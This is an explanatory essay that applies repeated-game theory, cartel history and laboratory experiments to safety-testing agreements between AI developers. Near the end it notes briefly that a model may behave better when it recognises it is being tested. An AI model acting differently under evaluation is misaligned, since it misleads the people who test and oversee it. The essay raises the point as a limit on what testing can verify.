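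Dal Bó and Fréchette compare such estimates for 17 treatments. Three strategies account for most of the play in 15 of them: constant breach, permanent withdrawal and tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. The estimated share of permanent withdrawal ranges from zero to 43 per cent. When subjects wrote down their plans, about 35 per cent chose permanent withdrawal in the treatments where cooperation paid best, and 6 to 17 per cent did in the others.

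Against a partner who always breaches, tit-for-tat and permanent withdrawal lead to the same moves, so the choice between them doesn't affect the stricter threshold. They differ in what happens after a single lapse. The evidence supports the general claim that people answer a breach with a breach, but only a minority appear to do so permanently.

Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, disputes this account of the strategies. He agrees that subjects predictably cooperate above the threshold of Blonski and colleagues, but argues that they follow a partly random rule. They cooperate after both have cooperated, breach after both have breached, and otherwise choose at random. This kind of equilibrium first becomes possible at the same discount factor as the stricter condition, so the threshold alone cannot distinguish the two accounts. The survey disputes a later version of the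 argument. In games after the fourth that lasted more than one round, five simple non-random strategies (the three above, unconditional cooperation, and a variant of tit-for-tat that starts with a breach) perfectly fit 84 per cent of the play.

### Experiments with AI agents

Two studies from 2026 put AI agents into repeated games. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people in Britain play seven games each. Three groups played against a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. One of these could not talk to the chatbot, one could chat with it before each game, and one could chat with it before every round. A fourth group played against other people and chatted with them before every round. The chance of another round was 0.8, above both δ* and the stricter threshold of 0.65. At these payoffs, participants should have cooperated if they thought their partner was at least 27 per cent likely to reciprocate.

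The chatbot was a much safer partner than that, opening with cooperation in at least 98 per cent of games when participants could not talk to it. Yet those participants cooperated in only 49 per cent of rounds, and the researchers estimate that 40 per cent of them followed constant breach. A conversation before the game raised cooperation to 84 per cent, and one before every round raised it to 85 per cent. The payoffs and the continuation probability were the same in all groups, so the change must have come from what people expected of the chatbot, or from a sense of obligation after talking to it.

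With chat before every round, both sides cooperated in 83 per cent of rounds when the partner was the chatbot and in 69 per cent when it was a person. This comparison is less reliable because the human pairs played in a different laboratory and had 40 seconds to talk instead of 120. The participants' own cooperation rates differed by only about 8 percentage points, and the difference was no longer statistically clear in the last three games.

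Participants almost always kept a promise to cooperate, but when they had threatened to punish a breach and their partner then breached, they carried out the threat only about half the time. This may be the most relevant finding for permanent withdrawal. Under subgame perfection, a player has no reason to back down alone, but many of these players did. They may have hoped to restart cooperation, which their partner would have welcomed.

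Because δ never changed, this experiment does not show whether GPT-5.2 would stop cooperating below the threshold. Research on older models gives some reason to doubt that it would. Anwar and Georgalos recount that two GPT-3.5 agents playing each other cooperated at high rates that hardly varied with the continuation probability. GPT-4 did not respond to that probability either, and tended not to forgive a single breach. A model trained on human writing may cooperate because people in stories about such situations usually do. If so, its high cooperation rate is weak evidence about whether the threat of withdrawal works.

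Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, offers a proof that under certain conditions, AI agents without special training will over time come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Each agent must learn the other's strategy from the history of play. It draws a guess about that strategy, favouring guesses that fit the history well, and chooses the plan that does best against that guess. One condition is that each agent starts out giving some weight to the strategy the other is really using.

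According to the theory, an agent that only predicts the next move and picks its best reply should settle on an equilibrium of the single round. In the prisoner's dilemma this means mutual breach, however likely the game is to continue. To sustain cooperation, an agent has to compare whole plans for the future. Kang tested this with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five games that ranged from the prisoner's dilemma to a contest over marketing promotions. Copies of the model played each other under three decision rules: its default behaviour, next-move prediction, and the planning procedure from the proof. The reported simulations agreed with the theory.

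This shows how an agent must reason for a threshold to affect its behavior. In the Samaritan's dilemma described earlier, a discount factor above one half supports cooperation only if the helper looks beyond the immediate loss from refusing to help. But the proof guarantees only convergence to some equilibrium, possibly one in which nobody ever cooperates. It gives no reason to expect AI agents to be better than students at choosing a good equilibrium.

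### How far the findings carry over to firms

The student experiments are the best evidence that the threshold has a causal effect, because the experimenter can change δ and the payoffs one at a time, which no one can do with real firms. However, the stakes were small, and the players were anonymous individuals who did not answer to managers or shareholders. They also played in pairs and saw every move correctly, whereas a testing agreement may have several members who observe each other imperfectly.

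Students responded strongly to the continuation probability, δ, only after playing a number of complete repeated games. Two AI developers entering their first testing agreement are in the position of students playing their first game, when δ had little effect, and they may never play a second with the same rival. But firms can hire people to work out their incentives, and they can talk to each other. Anwar and Georgalos found that a single conversation had a large effect, and they cite an earlier experiment between human players in which talking before the game raised cooperation by 53 percentage points. A new agreement may therefore depend more on what the firms say to each other at the start than on whether δ is 0.7 or 0.8.

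AI agents are weaker stand-ins for firms. GPT-5.2 had no money at stake and no engineers' time to save, and each game started with a fresh copy that had no memory of earlier games. Its behavior would matter directly if developers let such agents run routine parts of a testing agreement, such as deciding how much effort to put into testing a rival's model. Those developers would want to know whether the agents respond to the value of future cooperation at all, and the experiments on older models suggest they should not assume so.

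Researchers can survey managers of real alliances about things a laboratory cannot reproduce, such as how a partner reacted to a missed deadline, and about how long they expect the alliance to last. If alliances with longer expected horizons work better, that would be consistent with the theory but would not prove it, because managers also have reason to expect a long future when an alliance is going well. Surveys can easily miss alliances that have already collapsed, and they rarely yield figures for the payoffs T, R, P and S. They could therefore show whether firms cooperate more when they expect future dealings, but not where the threshold lies.

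## Permanent withdrawal and milder punishments

Only a minority of subjects in these experiments responded to a breach by withdrawing permanently, and firms may not need to do so. Permanent withdrawal has the lowest threshold of any punishment in the running example, but it ends all later cooperation, which the injured firm also values. A milder punishment is enough if it costs the breaching firm more than it gained from the breach and the injured firm has reason to carry it out.

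### Withdrawal for a few rounds

Suppose that after a breach both firms stop testing for L rounds and then resume. The breacher gains T − R at once and loses R − P in each of the L rounds, so the threat deters breach if

(R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δᴸ) ≥ T − R.

In the running example both differences are 4, so the sum of the powers of δ must be at least 1. At δ = 0.75 the sum is 0.75 for one round and 0.75 + 0.5625, or about 1.31, for two. Two rounds of withdrawal therefore deter breach, but one does not. The lowest δ at which withdrawal deters breach is 0.62 for two rounds and 0.54 for three, which is close to the 0.5 for permanent withdrawal. As with permanent withdrawal, neither firm would gain by resuming alone.

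A shorter withdrawal deters breach by a smaller margin. At δ = 0.75, a breach leaves a firm 8 worse off under permanent withdrawal but only 1.25 worse off under two rounds. If the gain from breach were 5.5 instead of 4, two rounds would no longer be enough. The firm with the better in-house testers, for which P is 4, loses only 2 in each round of withdrawal, so deterring it takes four rounds. If its own testing were worth as much to it as the joint arrangement, it would lose nothing from withdrawal of any length.

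Tit for tat looks milder still, because it answers one breach with one breach. A firm that breaches once and then cooperates while its partner retaliates gains 4 and loses 6 a round later, so the threat deters it if δ is at least 2/3. But if both firms follow the rule strictly, firm B's retaliation becomes a breach that firm A must answer, and their payoffs alternate between 10 and 0 indefinitely. At δ = 0.75 this sequence is worth about 22.9 to B when it retaliates, while overlooking the original breach is worth 24. Tit for tat therefore fails to deter a breach below 2/3, and above 2/3 the injured firm does better to overlook one. At exactly 2/3, once both firms have breached, the rule keeps them breaching forever, which is worth 6 to each, but a firm that cooperated once would start the alternation and get 12. Tit for tat is therefore not subgame perfect at any discount factor in this example.

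### A short, severe punishment

Stopping tests is the worst thing a firm can do to its partner in the running example. Firms that also compete in a market can usually do more harm, for instance by selling below cost. The economist Dilip Abreu argues, in a passage quoted in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (yyasuda, 2005), that the limits of collusion depend fundamentally on how severe a punishment the firms can credibly threaten. *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (Abreu, 1986) showed that when identical firms all suffer the same punishment, the most severe credible one has a "stick-and-carrot" form, in which the firms go through a phase that is bad for all of them and then return to cooperation.

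Extending the example shows why this can work where permanent withdrawal fails. Suppose the firms can also fight a price war that leaves each with −4 for the round, and that a firm that stays out while its rival fights gets 0. After a breach, they fight for one round and then cooperate again. If either firm stays out, they repeat the war in the next round. A firm that breaches gains 4 in that round but loses 10 in the next, so the threat deters a breach if δ is at least 0.4. Staying out of the war brings the same gain and loss, so the firms are willing to fight under the same condition. Firms with a discount factor of 0.45 could cooperate under this threat but not under permanent withdrawal.

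Firms are willing to fight only if a firm that fails to punish is itself punished. Abreu (1988) built this into a general framework in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, where a set of strategies consists of an intended path of play and the paths that players switch to after any deviation. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare likewise explain that firms accept a punishment that hurts them because failing to carry it out would prolong it and delay the reward.

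A price war is probably more useful as an illustration of punishment than as a clause in a testing agreement. Antitrust law limits how rivals may jointly punish a member, and a harsh penalty does more damage than a mild one if a firm imposes it by mistake. Harsh punishments can also backfire when firms observe different things. *Localized competition, multimarket operation, and collusive behavior* models firms with private information about their rivals' past actions. It finds that permanent punishment is too severe when the discount factor is high, and that the standard stick-and-carrot punishment is too severe at every discount factor, so that only a modified version works.

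### The temptation to start again

Every punishment described so far hurts the injured firm as well as the breacher. At δ = 0.75, two rounds of withdrawal cost each firm 7 compared with resuming cooperation at once, and permanent withdrawal costs each 16. Both would therefore welcome a proposal to skip the punishment. If firm A foresees this, it can collect 4 from a breach and avoid the punishment.

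Farrell and Maskin see an inconsistency in the usual argument for permanent withdrawal. The argument assumes that firms can sustain cooperation, but also that they will abandon it forever if one of them cheats once. Firms that believed they could sustain cooperation would have little reason not to return to it.

They therefore propose a stricter test than subgame perfection. An equilibrium is "weakly renegotiation-proof" if no history leads to a continuation that both players like less than another continuation of the same equilibrium. Permanent withdrawal and two-round withdrawal both fail, because both firms prefer the continuation in which nobody has breached. Never cooperating passes because it has only one continuation, so an equilibrium can pass the test without being a good one. A stronger version also compares the equilibrium with other weakly renegotiation-proof ones, but in some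 games no equilibrium passes it.

The objection is strongest if the firms can agree on a fresh start quickly. If lawyers and executives need two rounds to settle a dispute, the delay itself works as two rounds of withdrawal, which is enough to deter a breach at δ = 0.75. If they can settle before the next round, the threat no longer deters. Dispute procedures set up in advance might therefore weaken deterrence, unless the settlement itself penalizes the breacher.

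Game theorists disagree about how much power to give such negotiations. Farrell and Maskin discuss work by Geir Asheim in which either firm can insist on returning to the original rules at any time. The breacher may then refuse a fresh start, because the other firm could accept it, exploit the breacher for a round and then invoke the old rules without being punished. The argument is ingenious, but it requires the firms to still respect rules they have just agreed to set aside.

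### Making the breacher work alone

In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, van Damme (1986) proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone, even if they can renegotiate. The punishments that sustain these outcomes always profit the punisher. The proof refuted Joseph Farrell's 1983 conjecture that only repeated mutual breach would survive renegotiation, which a review of the paper's 1989 journal version calls "spectacularly wrong".

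The remedy is for firm A to do penance after a breach by testing firm B's model properly for one round while B does no testing in return. B gets 10 in that round, 4 more than if it had forgiven A, so it has no incentive to forgive. Both firms then resume normal cooperation. The arrangement has to meet two conditions for A.

A must not want to breach in the first place. By breaching it gets T now and S in the next round, where it would otherwise have had R twice, so the penance deters it if

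R + δR ≥ T + δS,

which gives δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 4/6, or 2/3.

A must also be willing to do its penance. If it refuses, it gets P instead of S that round but still owes the penance in the next. Accepting is better if (1 − δ)S + δR ≥ P, which gives δ ≥ (P − S)/(R − S) = 1/3. The condition for deterrence is stricter, so one round of penance works when δ is at least 2/3.

With one round of penance, the threshold is 2/3, and at δ = 0.75 the breacher ends up only 0.5 worse off than if it had kept its word. Two rounds widen that margin to about 3.9 and lower the threshold to 0.58. A third would raise the threshold to 0.69, because a less patient firm would rather refuse than work alone for so long. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, a short reply to van Damme, Farrell and Maskin (1989) note that renegotiation need not shrink the range of discount factors that support cooperation in the prisoner's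 dilemma. With a suitable schedule of punishments, firms can cooperate down to the ordinary threshold, which is 0.5 here.

The table compares the responses. The last column gives the injured firm's gain or loss, at δ = 0.75, from carrying out each response rather than overlooking the breach. All figures are illustrative.

| Response to a breach | Lowest δ that deters | Effect on the injured firm |
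|---|---|---|
| Permanent withdrawal | 0.50 | −16 |
| Withdrawal for two rounds | 0.62 | −7 |
| Withdrawal for three rounds | 0.54 | −9.3 |
| Tit for tat | 0.67 | −1.1 |
| One round of price war, if available | 0.40 | −10 |
| One round of penance | 0.67 | +4 |
| Two rounds of penance | 0.58 | +7 |

Penance has practical drawbacks. The breacher has to accept that it was at fault, which a firm accused of a careless test will often deny. It must then work diligently for a partner that does nothing in return, and a firm that has just skimped on one test might skimp on the penance test too.

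The prisoner's dilemma is also an unusually favourable case because, as Farrell and Maskin explain, one player can hold the other to the worst payoff it can be forced to accept and itself earn more than under cooperation. Pricing games rarely allow this. In their example of two firms that choose how much to produce, renegotiation-proof collusion at the highest joint profit requires each firm to get more than a ninth of that profit. If the firms choose prices instead, each needs almost a third. In a variant of stone-scissors-paper, players who expect to renegotiate can do no better than in a single round.

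In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found an error in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's general result and repaired the proof under slightly stronger conditions. Readers can check the calculation for one round of penance directly, without relying on that proof. An agreement among several developers is a harder case because Farrell and Maskin doubt that their concepts suit games with more than two players, where some players could renegotiate without the rest.

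### When withdrawal removes a safeguard

A developer that stops testing a rival's model may leave a dangerous flaw undiscovered, and that flaw could harm people who had no part in the breach. If the arrangement has a 75 per cent chance of surviving each round, permanent withdrawal eliminates an average of three rounds of joint testing after the breach, while a two-round withdrawal eliminates an average of 1.3. The payoffs in the running example leave out this harm, so a punishment that suits both firms can still be bad for the public.

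The harm can also weaken the threat. Suppose an accident with either firm's model would bring lawsuits and new regulation on both, so that P falls from 2 to −1 while the other payoffs stay the same. The formula for permanent withdrawal then gives a lower threshold, 4/11 (about 0.36) instead of 0.5. But the injured firm would now rather keep testing than carry out its threat, because it gets 0 if it tests alone and −1 if nobody tests. If the breacher expects this, it can keep collecting 10 in every round.

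Askell and colleagues list a shared downside (lower P) and low exposure (higher S) among the factors that make cooperation more attractive, but once S exceeds P, permanent withdrawal by both firms is no longer subgame perfect. The problem is worst for the developer that cares most about safety, because its rivals have the least reason to believe it would stop cooperating.

Penance avoids part of the difficulty. The breacher keeps testing, the injured firm gains by withholding its own tests, and the threshold in the modified example is still 2/3. However, the breacher's model goes without an outside test for a round, whereas a fine would let both firms keep testing. At δ = 0.75, a fine of 5.4 due in the next round has a present value of about 4.05, slightly more than the breacher gained. An agreement could also exempt urgent warnings from any punishment, so that a firm would always report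 a serious danger and withhold only routine help, such as advice on test methods.

### Withdrawing something else

Rival developers often have other dealings with each other. One may buy access to the other's models, and both may sit on a body that writes technical standards. Either could respond to a careless test by withdrawing from one of these arrangements while continuing the tests.

*Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) identifies conditions under which meeting in several markets helps firms collude. A firm that breaches in one market can lose profits in all of them, so it may breach in all of them at once. It must therefore weigh the total gain against the total later loss.

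The firm with the better in-house testers had a discount factor of 0.6, below its threshold of 0.67. Breaching the testing agreement gains it 4, while the later losses of 2 a round are worth only 3 today. If the firm also has a commercial agreement with the same rival, breaking that one would gain it 1 at once and lose it 3 in every later round, a loss worth 4.5 today. If a breach of either agreement ends both, the combined threshold is 0.5, and the firm keeps both agreements because a breach would gain it at most 5 and lose it 7.5.

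Linking a second agreement to the first helps only if the threat of losing the second is more than enough to deter cheating on it. If the commercial agreement had the same payoffs as the testing agreement, linking them would double both the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment, leaving the threshold at 0.67. More contact is therefore not always better. For American airlines, *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* estimates that carriers that meet on few routes do not cooperate in setting fares, while those that meet on many coordinate almost perfectly, so additional contact makes a difference only when the existing level is low or moderate. These estimates depend on a model of how airlines compete, but they suggest that links of this kind can matter in practice.

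Whether the threat is believable depends partly on what is withdrawn. Cutting off commercial access, as Anthropic did to a competitor in 2025, costs the supplier revenue, so it too may be tempted to relent. Suspending a rival from a standards body costs the remaining members less money, but they have to agree to it, and standards written without a leading developer may be worth less to everyone. In both cases, a temporary suspension has an advantage over a permanent one, because a firm that has permanently lost access has no further punishment to fear for careless testing.

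Linking also means that an argument over the quality of one test could end a profitable business relationship. A firm that fears this may decline to join the testing agreement.

### How the Sugar Institute answered cheating

The best record of how rivals respond to breaches comes from the Sugar Institute, an American cartel of fourteen firms with nearly all the country's cane sugar refining capacity. The firms formed it in December 1927, and it operated until the Supreme Court ruled its practices illegal in 1936. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, studied more than 500 pages of notes on its meetings between January 1929 and mid-1930. Louis Placé, a vice president of a mid-sized refinery in Philadelphia, wrote the notes for about six colleagues and did not expect outsiders to read them.

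The Institute banned quantity discounts, long-term contracts and other practices that could hide a price cut, but it did not fix prices directly. The refiners raised their margins by about 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds of sugar. Some refiners still cheated, and the others usually let occasional incidents pass. They matched open violations, or a consistent pattern of cheating on one kind of term, "in degree and kind". Only massive cheating led to the harsh competition that standard theory predicts after any breach. Genesove and Mullin attribute part of this restraint to the refiners' contracts with their sales agents.

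Weekly meetings served much of the purpose that punishment serves in theory. A refiner could announce an unusual move in advance so that the others would not mistake it for cheating, and members accused of a violation could explain themselves. Genesove and Mullin argue that theorists misunderstand renegotiation because they assume agreements are complete. Real agreements have gaps, and the refiners had to keep revising theirs as circumstances changed. When an agreement is incomplete, talking after an apparent breach can repair it without excusing the violator.

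The case shows that a profitable arrangement can survive for years with limited retaliation, though limited retaliation may not have been enough by itself. The refiners may have held back from massive cheating because they feared a price war. The notes also cover only about a year and a half and reflect one firm's view.

### Renegotiation in the laboratory

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested the effect of communication in an experimental game where cooperation was an equilibrium only if the players understood that cheating would bring punishment. Credible threats to punish, made before play began, were the most effective messages, but promises to collude also helped. When players could choose only from a limited set of messages, they did not make credible threats, even though the set included threats.

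Cooper and Kühn found that a chance to renegotiate made collusion easier, although theory suggests it should undermine cooperation by making those threats empty. This may be because renegotiating lets players complain about a breach and rebuild trust, as the sugar refiners did. Anwar and Georgalos's participants also cooperated at high rates, although they often failed to carry out their threats. These results weaken the renegotiation objection as a prediction about behaviour, though small groups of students playing for modest sums may feel more bound by what they have said than a company's lawyers would.

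### A programme without sanctions

The chemical industry's experience shows that mild punishment is different from none. Its American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety commitments, in 1989. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) attributes the launch to the industry's poor public image. Chemical firms' incentives resemble those of AI developers, because much of the harm falls on the whole industry when one firm fails to regulate itself. According to Lenox, this means the wrong firms may join, members may neglect their commitments, and outsiders benefit without contributing.

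King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the programme to test two opposing views. Its supporters expected shared norms and peer pressure to improve members' behaviour, while critics expected firms to exploit a scheme that did not penalise them. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome even strong pressure to conform, and that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions.

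Firms in the study chose whether to join the programme, so differences between members and non-members may partly reflect which firms joined. The study also does not test permanent withdrawal, because the programme had no comparable penalty. But it is evidence against relying on goodwill alone, and it suggests that a shared interest in the industry's reputation is a poor substitute for a penalty on the individual firm that breaches.

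*fuqua study finds pollution problems*, a 2002 Duke Chronicle article, reports the association's reply that it had since replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a later account from the Tuck School of Business, King writes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of government regulation. He adds that they need clear and impartial evaluation of compliance, often by third parties, and a forum in which members can negotiate new rules.

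## Detecting a breach

The thresholds so far assume that a firm learns of a breach before the next round. In safety testing it could take much longer. If a firm skips part of its testing, the flaw it should have found may go unnoticed until a customer runs into it months later, and the firm profits in the meantime. A firm can also mistakenly punish a partner that did its part.

### Slow detection

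Suppose a breach goes unnoticed until it has paid for k rounds, after which the other firm withdraws permanently. The breaching firm gets T in each of those k rounds and P from then on, so the threat deters breach if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the old threshold, δ*, so the new threshold is δ* to the power 1/k. The table gives illustrative values for the running example and for the firm with better in-house testers.

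| Rounds before the partner notices (k) | Running example | Better in-house testers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

If a firm takes k rounds to notice a breach, the effect is the same as if the firms interacted only once every k rounds. At δ = 0.75, the first firm would keep its word if it could profit from a breach for two rounds before its partner noticed, but not if it could profit for three. The firm with the better testers would keep its word only if its partner noticed before the next round.

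### Uncertain detection

Some breaches may never come to light. Let d be the chance that the partner spots a breach before the next round, and suppose that it never finds out about one it misses then. A firm that breaches once gains T − R and runs a risk d of losing R − P in every later round. The threat deters it if

δd(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R.

In the running example, T − R and R − P are equal, so d must be at least (1 − δ)/δ. This minimum is one third at δ = 0.75 and one ninth at δ = 0.9, so patient firms can sustain cooperation even with quite poor monitoring.

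If d is zero, however, no discount factor is high enough to sustain cooperation. In 2019, a commentator on Askell and colleagues' paper argued that a repeated game in which the players never learn what the others did is no better than a single round. The commentator proposed transparency as a sixth factor to add to the paper's five.

The objection holds only if a firm cannot detect a breach from its own results. In the running example it can, since a firm that gets 0 instead of 6 knows that its partner breached. But the benefit of a real test depends partly on luck, because a thorough tester may find nothing in a sound model and a careless one may find a serious flaw by chance. If the payoffs are averages over many such outcomes, a firm may need several rounds to notice that it is getting less than it should.

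### False alarms

Suppose each round carries a 5 per cent chance that one firm mistakenly accuses the other. If nothing else ends the arrangement first, permanent withdrawal will end it after 20 rounds on average, even though both firms have been honest. At δ = 0.9, cooperation without false alarms is worth 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40, more to each firm than no cooperation. False alarms reduce this gain to 4/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 28.

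False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a firm that may lose the arrangement anyway has less reason to protect it. If f is the chance of an alarm when both firms are honest and d the chance of one after a breach, the condition in the running example becomes

d ≥ 2f + (1 − δ)/δ.

With a false alarm probability of f = 0.05 and a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the probability of detecting cheating, d, must be at least 0.21 to deter it, compared with 0.11 without false alarms. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not a firm has cheated cannot deter cheating, however harsh the punishment.

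A limited punishment does less damage when the accusation is wrong. If the firms withdraw for two rounds after an alarm and then resume, cooperation is worth about 37 instead of 28. But this deters breaches only if the partner spots at least 68 per cent of them, rather than 21 per cent. Firms with poor evidence must therefore choose between a mild punishment that may not deter breaches and a harsh one that will eventually destroy an honest partnership.

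### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how firms might sustain cooperation despite false alarms. In their model, several firms sell the same product, and the price stays high if they all restrict their output. Each firm sees only the market price, not its rivals' output. Because the price also moves with random changes in demand, a low price could mean that a rival overproduced or that customers bought less.

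The firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all start a price war, raising output to the single-round equilibrium level for a fixed number of periods before restricting it again. A firm that overproduces earns more at once but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium these two effects balance exactly, so no firm overproduces. Price wars still happen because demand sometimes drops far enough to push the price below the trigger.

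Each firm can work out that the others have not cheated, so all of them know that weak demand caused the low price, but they still carry out the punishment. Green and Porter explain that if the firms ignored low prices, nothing would deter overproduction, and restraint would no longer be in any firm's interest. A firm also doesn't gain by restricting its output alone during the price war. The firms could still gain by agreeing to call off the price war, and the case for doing so is unusually strong when no firm has cheated.

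Green and Porter report that firms under this scheme earn the most overall by giving up some profit in normal periods, because price wars can then be rarer or shorter. Developers with poor evidence about each other's conduct might likewise do better with a modest testing agreement that gives them less to gain from cheating.

Green and Porter assume that firms can change only their output, so a price war hurts every firm and the cartel cannot single out a suspect. A developer, by contrast, can suspend one partner while continuing to work with others. Before responding, it can also ask the partner what happened.

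### The railway cartel

Green and Porter thought American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their assumptions quite well. A cartel called the Joint Executive Committee, legal at the time, set the rates for carrying grain from Chicago to the East Coast. Its members included the New York Central, the Pennsylvania, and the Baltimore and Ohio railroads.

In a 2022 lecture at MIT, the economist Glenn Ellison described how the cartel monitored its members. Its consultant, Albert Fink, had workers count the railway cars that left Chicago, so every member knew how much the others carried. But members could not see whether a rival had secretly given a shipper a discount. If the Pennsylvania Railroad's share of the traffic jumped one week, the railroad might have been cheating, or more shippers might have wanted their grain in Philadelphia.

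Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railroads switched between collusive and noncooperative pricing. He rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs alone explained the movements in prices and quantities. According to Ellison's lecture, the estimates place about 28 per cent of the 328 weeks in price wars. The rate averaged about 16 cents per hundred pounds in those weeks and 28 cents in the others. When the first war began, the rate fell from 35 cents to 16 in a week, which is hard to explain by a change in costs.

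These results show that cooperation stopped and started, but not why. In Green and Porter's theory, price wars should follow evidence that suggests cheating. Ellison (1994) tested this in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* and found "some support" for it. He explained in the lecture that price wars seem to have been more likely to start after one railroad had carried an unusually large share of the grain, or after total demand had been unexpectedly high. Both effects were only marginally significant.

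The estimated deterrent also appears too small to have kept the railroads from cheating. Ellison thinks a railroad could have gained considerable traffic by cheating while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points. Perhaps Fink was too slow to respond. He may also have watched for signs missing from the surviving data, in which case the true deterrent was stronger than the estimates suggest. Data on only 8 to 11 price wars can hardly settle the matter, though Ellison did find suggestive evidence that the railroads gave secret discounts.

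Other researchers explain the breakdowns differently. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, find that unexpected shocks in commodity markets triggered them. That might still fit the theory, if the railroads mistook the effects of a shock for cheating. *The JEC Revisited* instead considers the railroads' heavy debts, and notes that a cartel of express companies, whose members were all creditors, had no breakdowns in the same period. On this account, the railroads' need for money may have contributed more to the breakdowns than their difficulty in detecting cheating.

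The case is therefore good evidence that rivals can return to cooperation after repeated breakdowns, but weaker evidence that imperfect monitoring kept them cooperating.

### Mistakes in the laboratory

An experimenter can create false alarms. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 subjects at Harvard play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer sometimes reversed their moves. After each round, the chance of another was 7/8. Subjects knew how often reversals happened and learned when one of their own moves had been reversed, but they could not tell whether a partner's breach was deliberate.

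In the treatment where cooperation paid best, the payoffs T, R, P and S were 8, 6, 0 and −2. The table compares the results for three error rates, using the last four games of each session. Subjects were lenient if they kept cooperating after a partner's first breach, and forgiving if they returned to cooperation after starting to punish.

| Share of moves reversed | Cooperation overall | Lenient responses | Forgiving responses |
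|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

A moderate error rate did not reduce cooperation, apparently because subjects allowed for it. Many wrote afterwards that they had attributed a partner's first breach to error. Cooperation fell at the higher error rate, even though subjects were still more lenient than in games without errors.

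Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies the subjects had used and simulated what each would earn against that mix. With one move in eight reversed and the payoffs above, the most profitable strategy in use was a lenient one that responds with a single breach, and only after the partner has breached twice in a row. Permanent withdrawal earned 19 per cent less, and only about 4 per cent of subjects used it. But when the benefit of cooperation was so low that constant breach was the only equilibrium, constant breach earned the most, and permanent withdrawal earned more than the strategies that waited for a second or third breach.

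A player who knows that a partner overlooks single breaches can exploit this leniency by breaching every second round without punishment. In the simulations, some strategies of this kind would have earned slightly more than the best one in use, but hardly any players discovered them. A company that employs people to study the agreement might discover such a strategy.

The stricter threshold predicted cooperation well in games without errors, but the experiment also suggests that it may predict less well when errors occur. Cooperation rose most between two treatments that both failed to meet a similar condition, and Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that such a condition has at best limited predictive power when there is noise. The estimates of which strategies participants used are also open to revision. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed the data and attributed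 most of the apparent use of tit for tat to a similar strategy that, unlike tit for tat, can be part of an equilibrium.

### What testing partners can see

Much like the railroads, developers who test each other's models can count many things, but the quality of the work is harder to see.

| Commitment | What the partner can verify | What it cannot easily verify |
|---|---|---|
| Give access to a model | That the interface works, and since when | That the model is as capable as the one in normal use |
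| Test the partner's model | That tests took place, and how many queries they involved | That the tester looked for the most serious flaws |
| Report the results | That a report arrived or was published | That it contains everything the tester found |
| Discard the data | That the tester says it has done so | That nobody used the model's outputs for training |

Some entries in the last column are easier to check than others. The arrangement Rai described covers commercial models, so a tester could open an ordinary customer account and compare its answers with those from the test version. If the test version refuses many more dangerous requests than the customer version, something is wrong. This check would not work for a model that the developer uses only internally.

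A firm could check whether a tester looks hard and reports what it finds by keeping quiet about a known flaw and seeing whether it appears in the report. Repeating this with several flaws would give a rough estimate of how much the tester misses. Even a diligent tester will miss some flaws, so a missed flaw is weak evidence of a breach. A model may also behave better than usual if it recognises that it is being tested.

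Suppose a careful tester misses a given flaw 20 per cent of the time and a careless one 80 per cent, and that a firm starts out 90 per cent sure that its partner is careful. After one missed flaw, the chance that the partner is careless is about 31 per cent. If misses are independent, it rises to 64 per cent after two and 88 per cent after three. A firm that withdrew after the first miss would probably be punishing a careful partner. An agreement might therefore require a pattern of failures before any penalty applies.

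Training on the partner's outputs is probably the hardest breach to detect. If a rival's next model resembles a firm's own, the rival may have trained on the firm's outputs, or both firms may have used similar public data and methods. If the chance of detection is close to zero, the prospect of future rounds does little to prevent the breach, and the firms need another protection. For example, they could limit the number of queries or run the tests on the model owner's computers so that the outputs never leave.

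Firms can also make mistaken accusations about access. A technical fault may look like a refusal to cooperate, and an ordinary update between two tests may look like a switch to a weaker model. Advance notice of updates would prevent some of these disputes, much as the sugar refiners' announcements kept unusual moves from looking like cheating.

### What an outside evaluator adds

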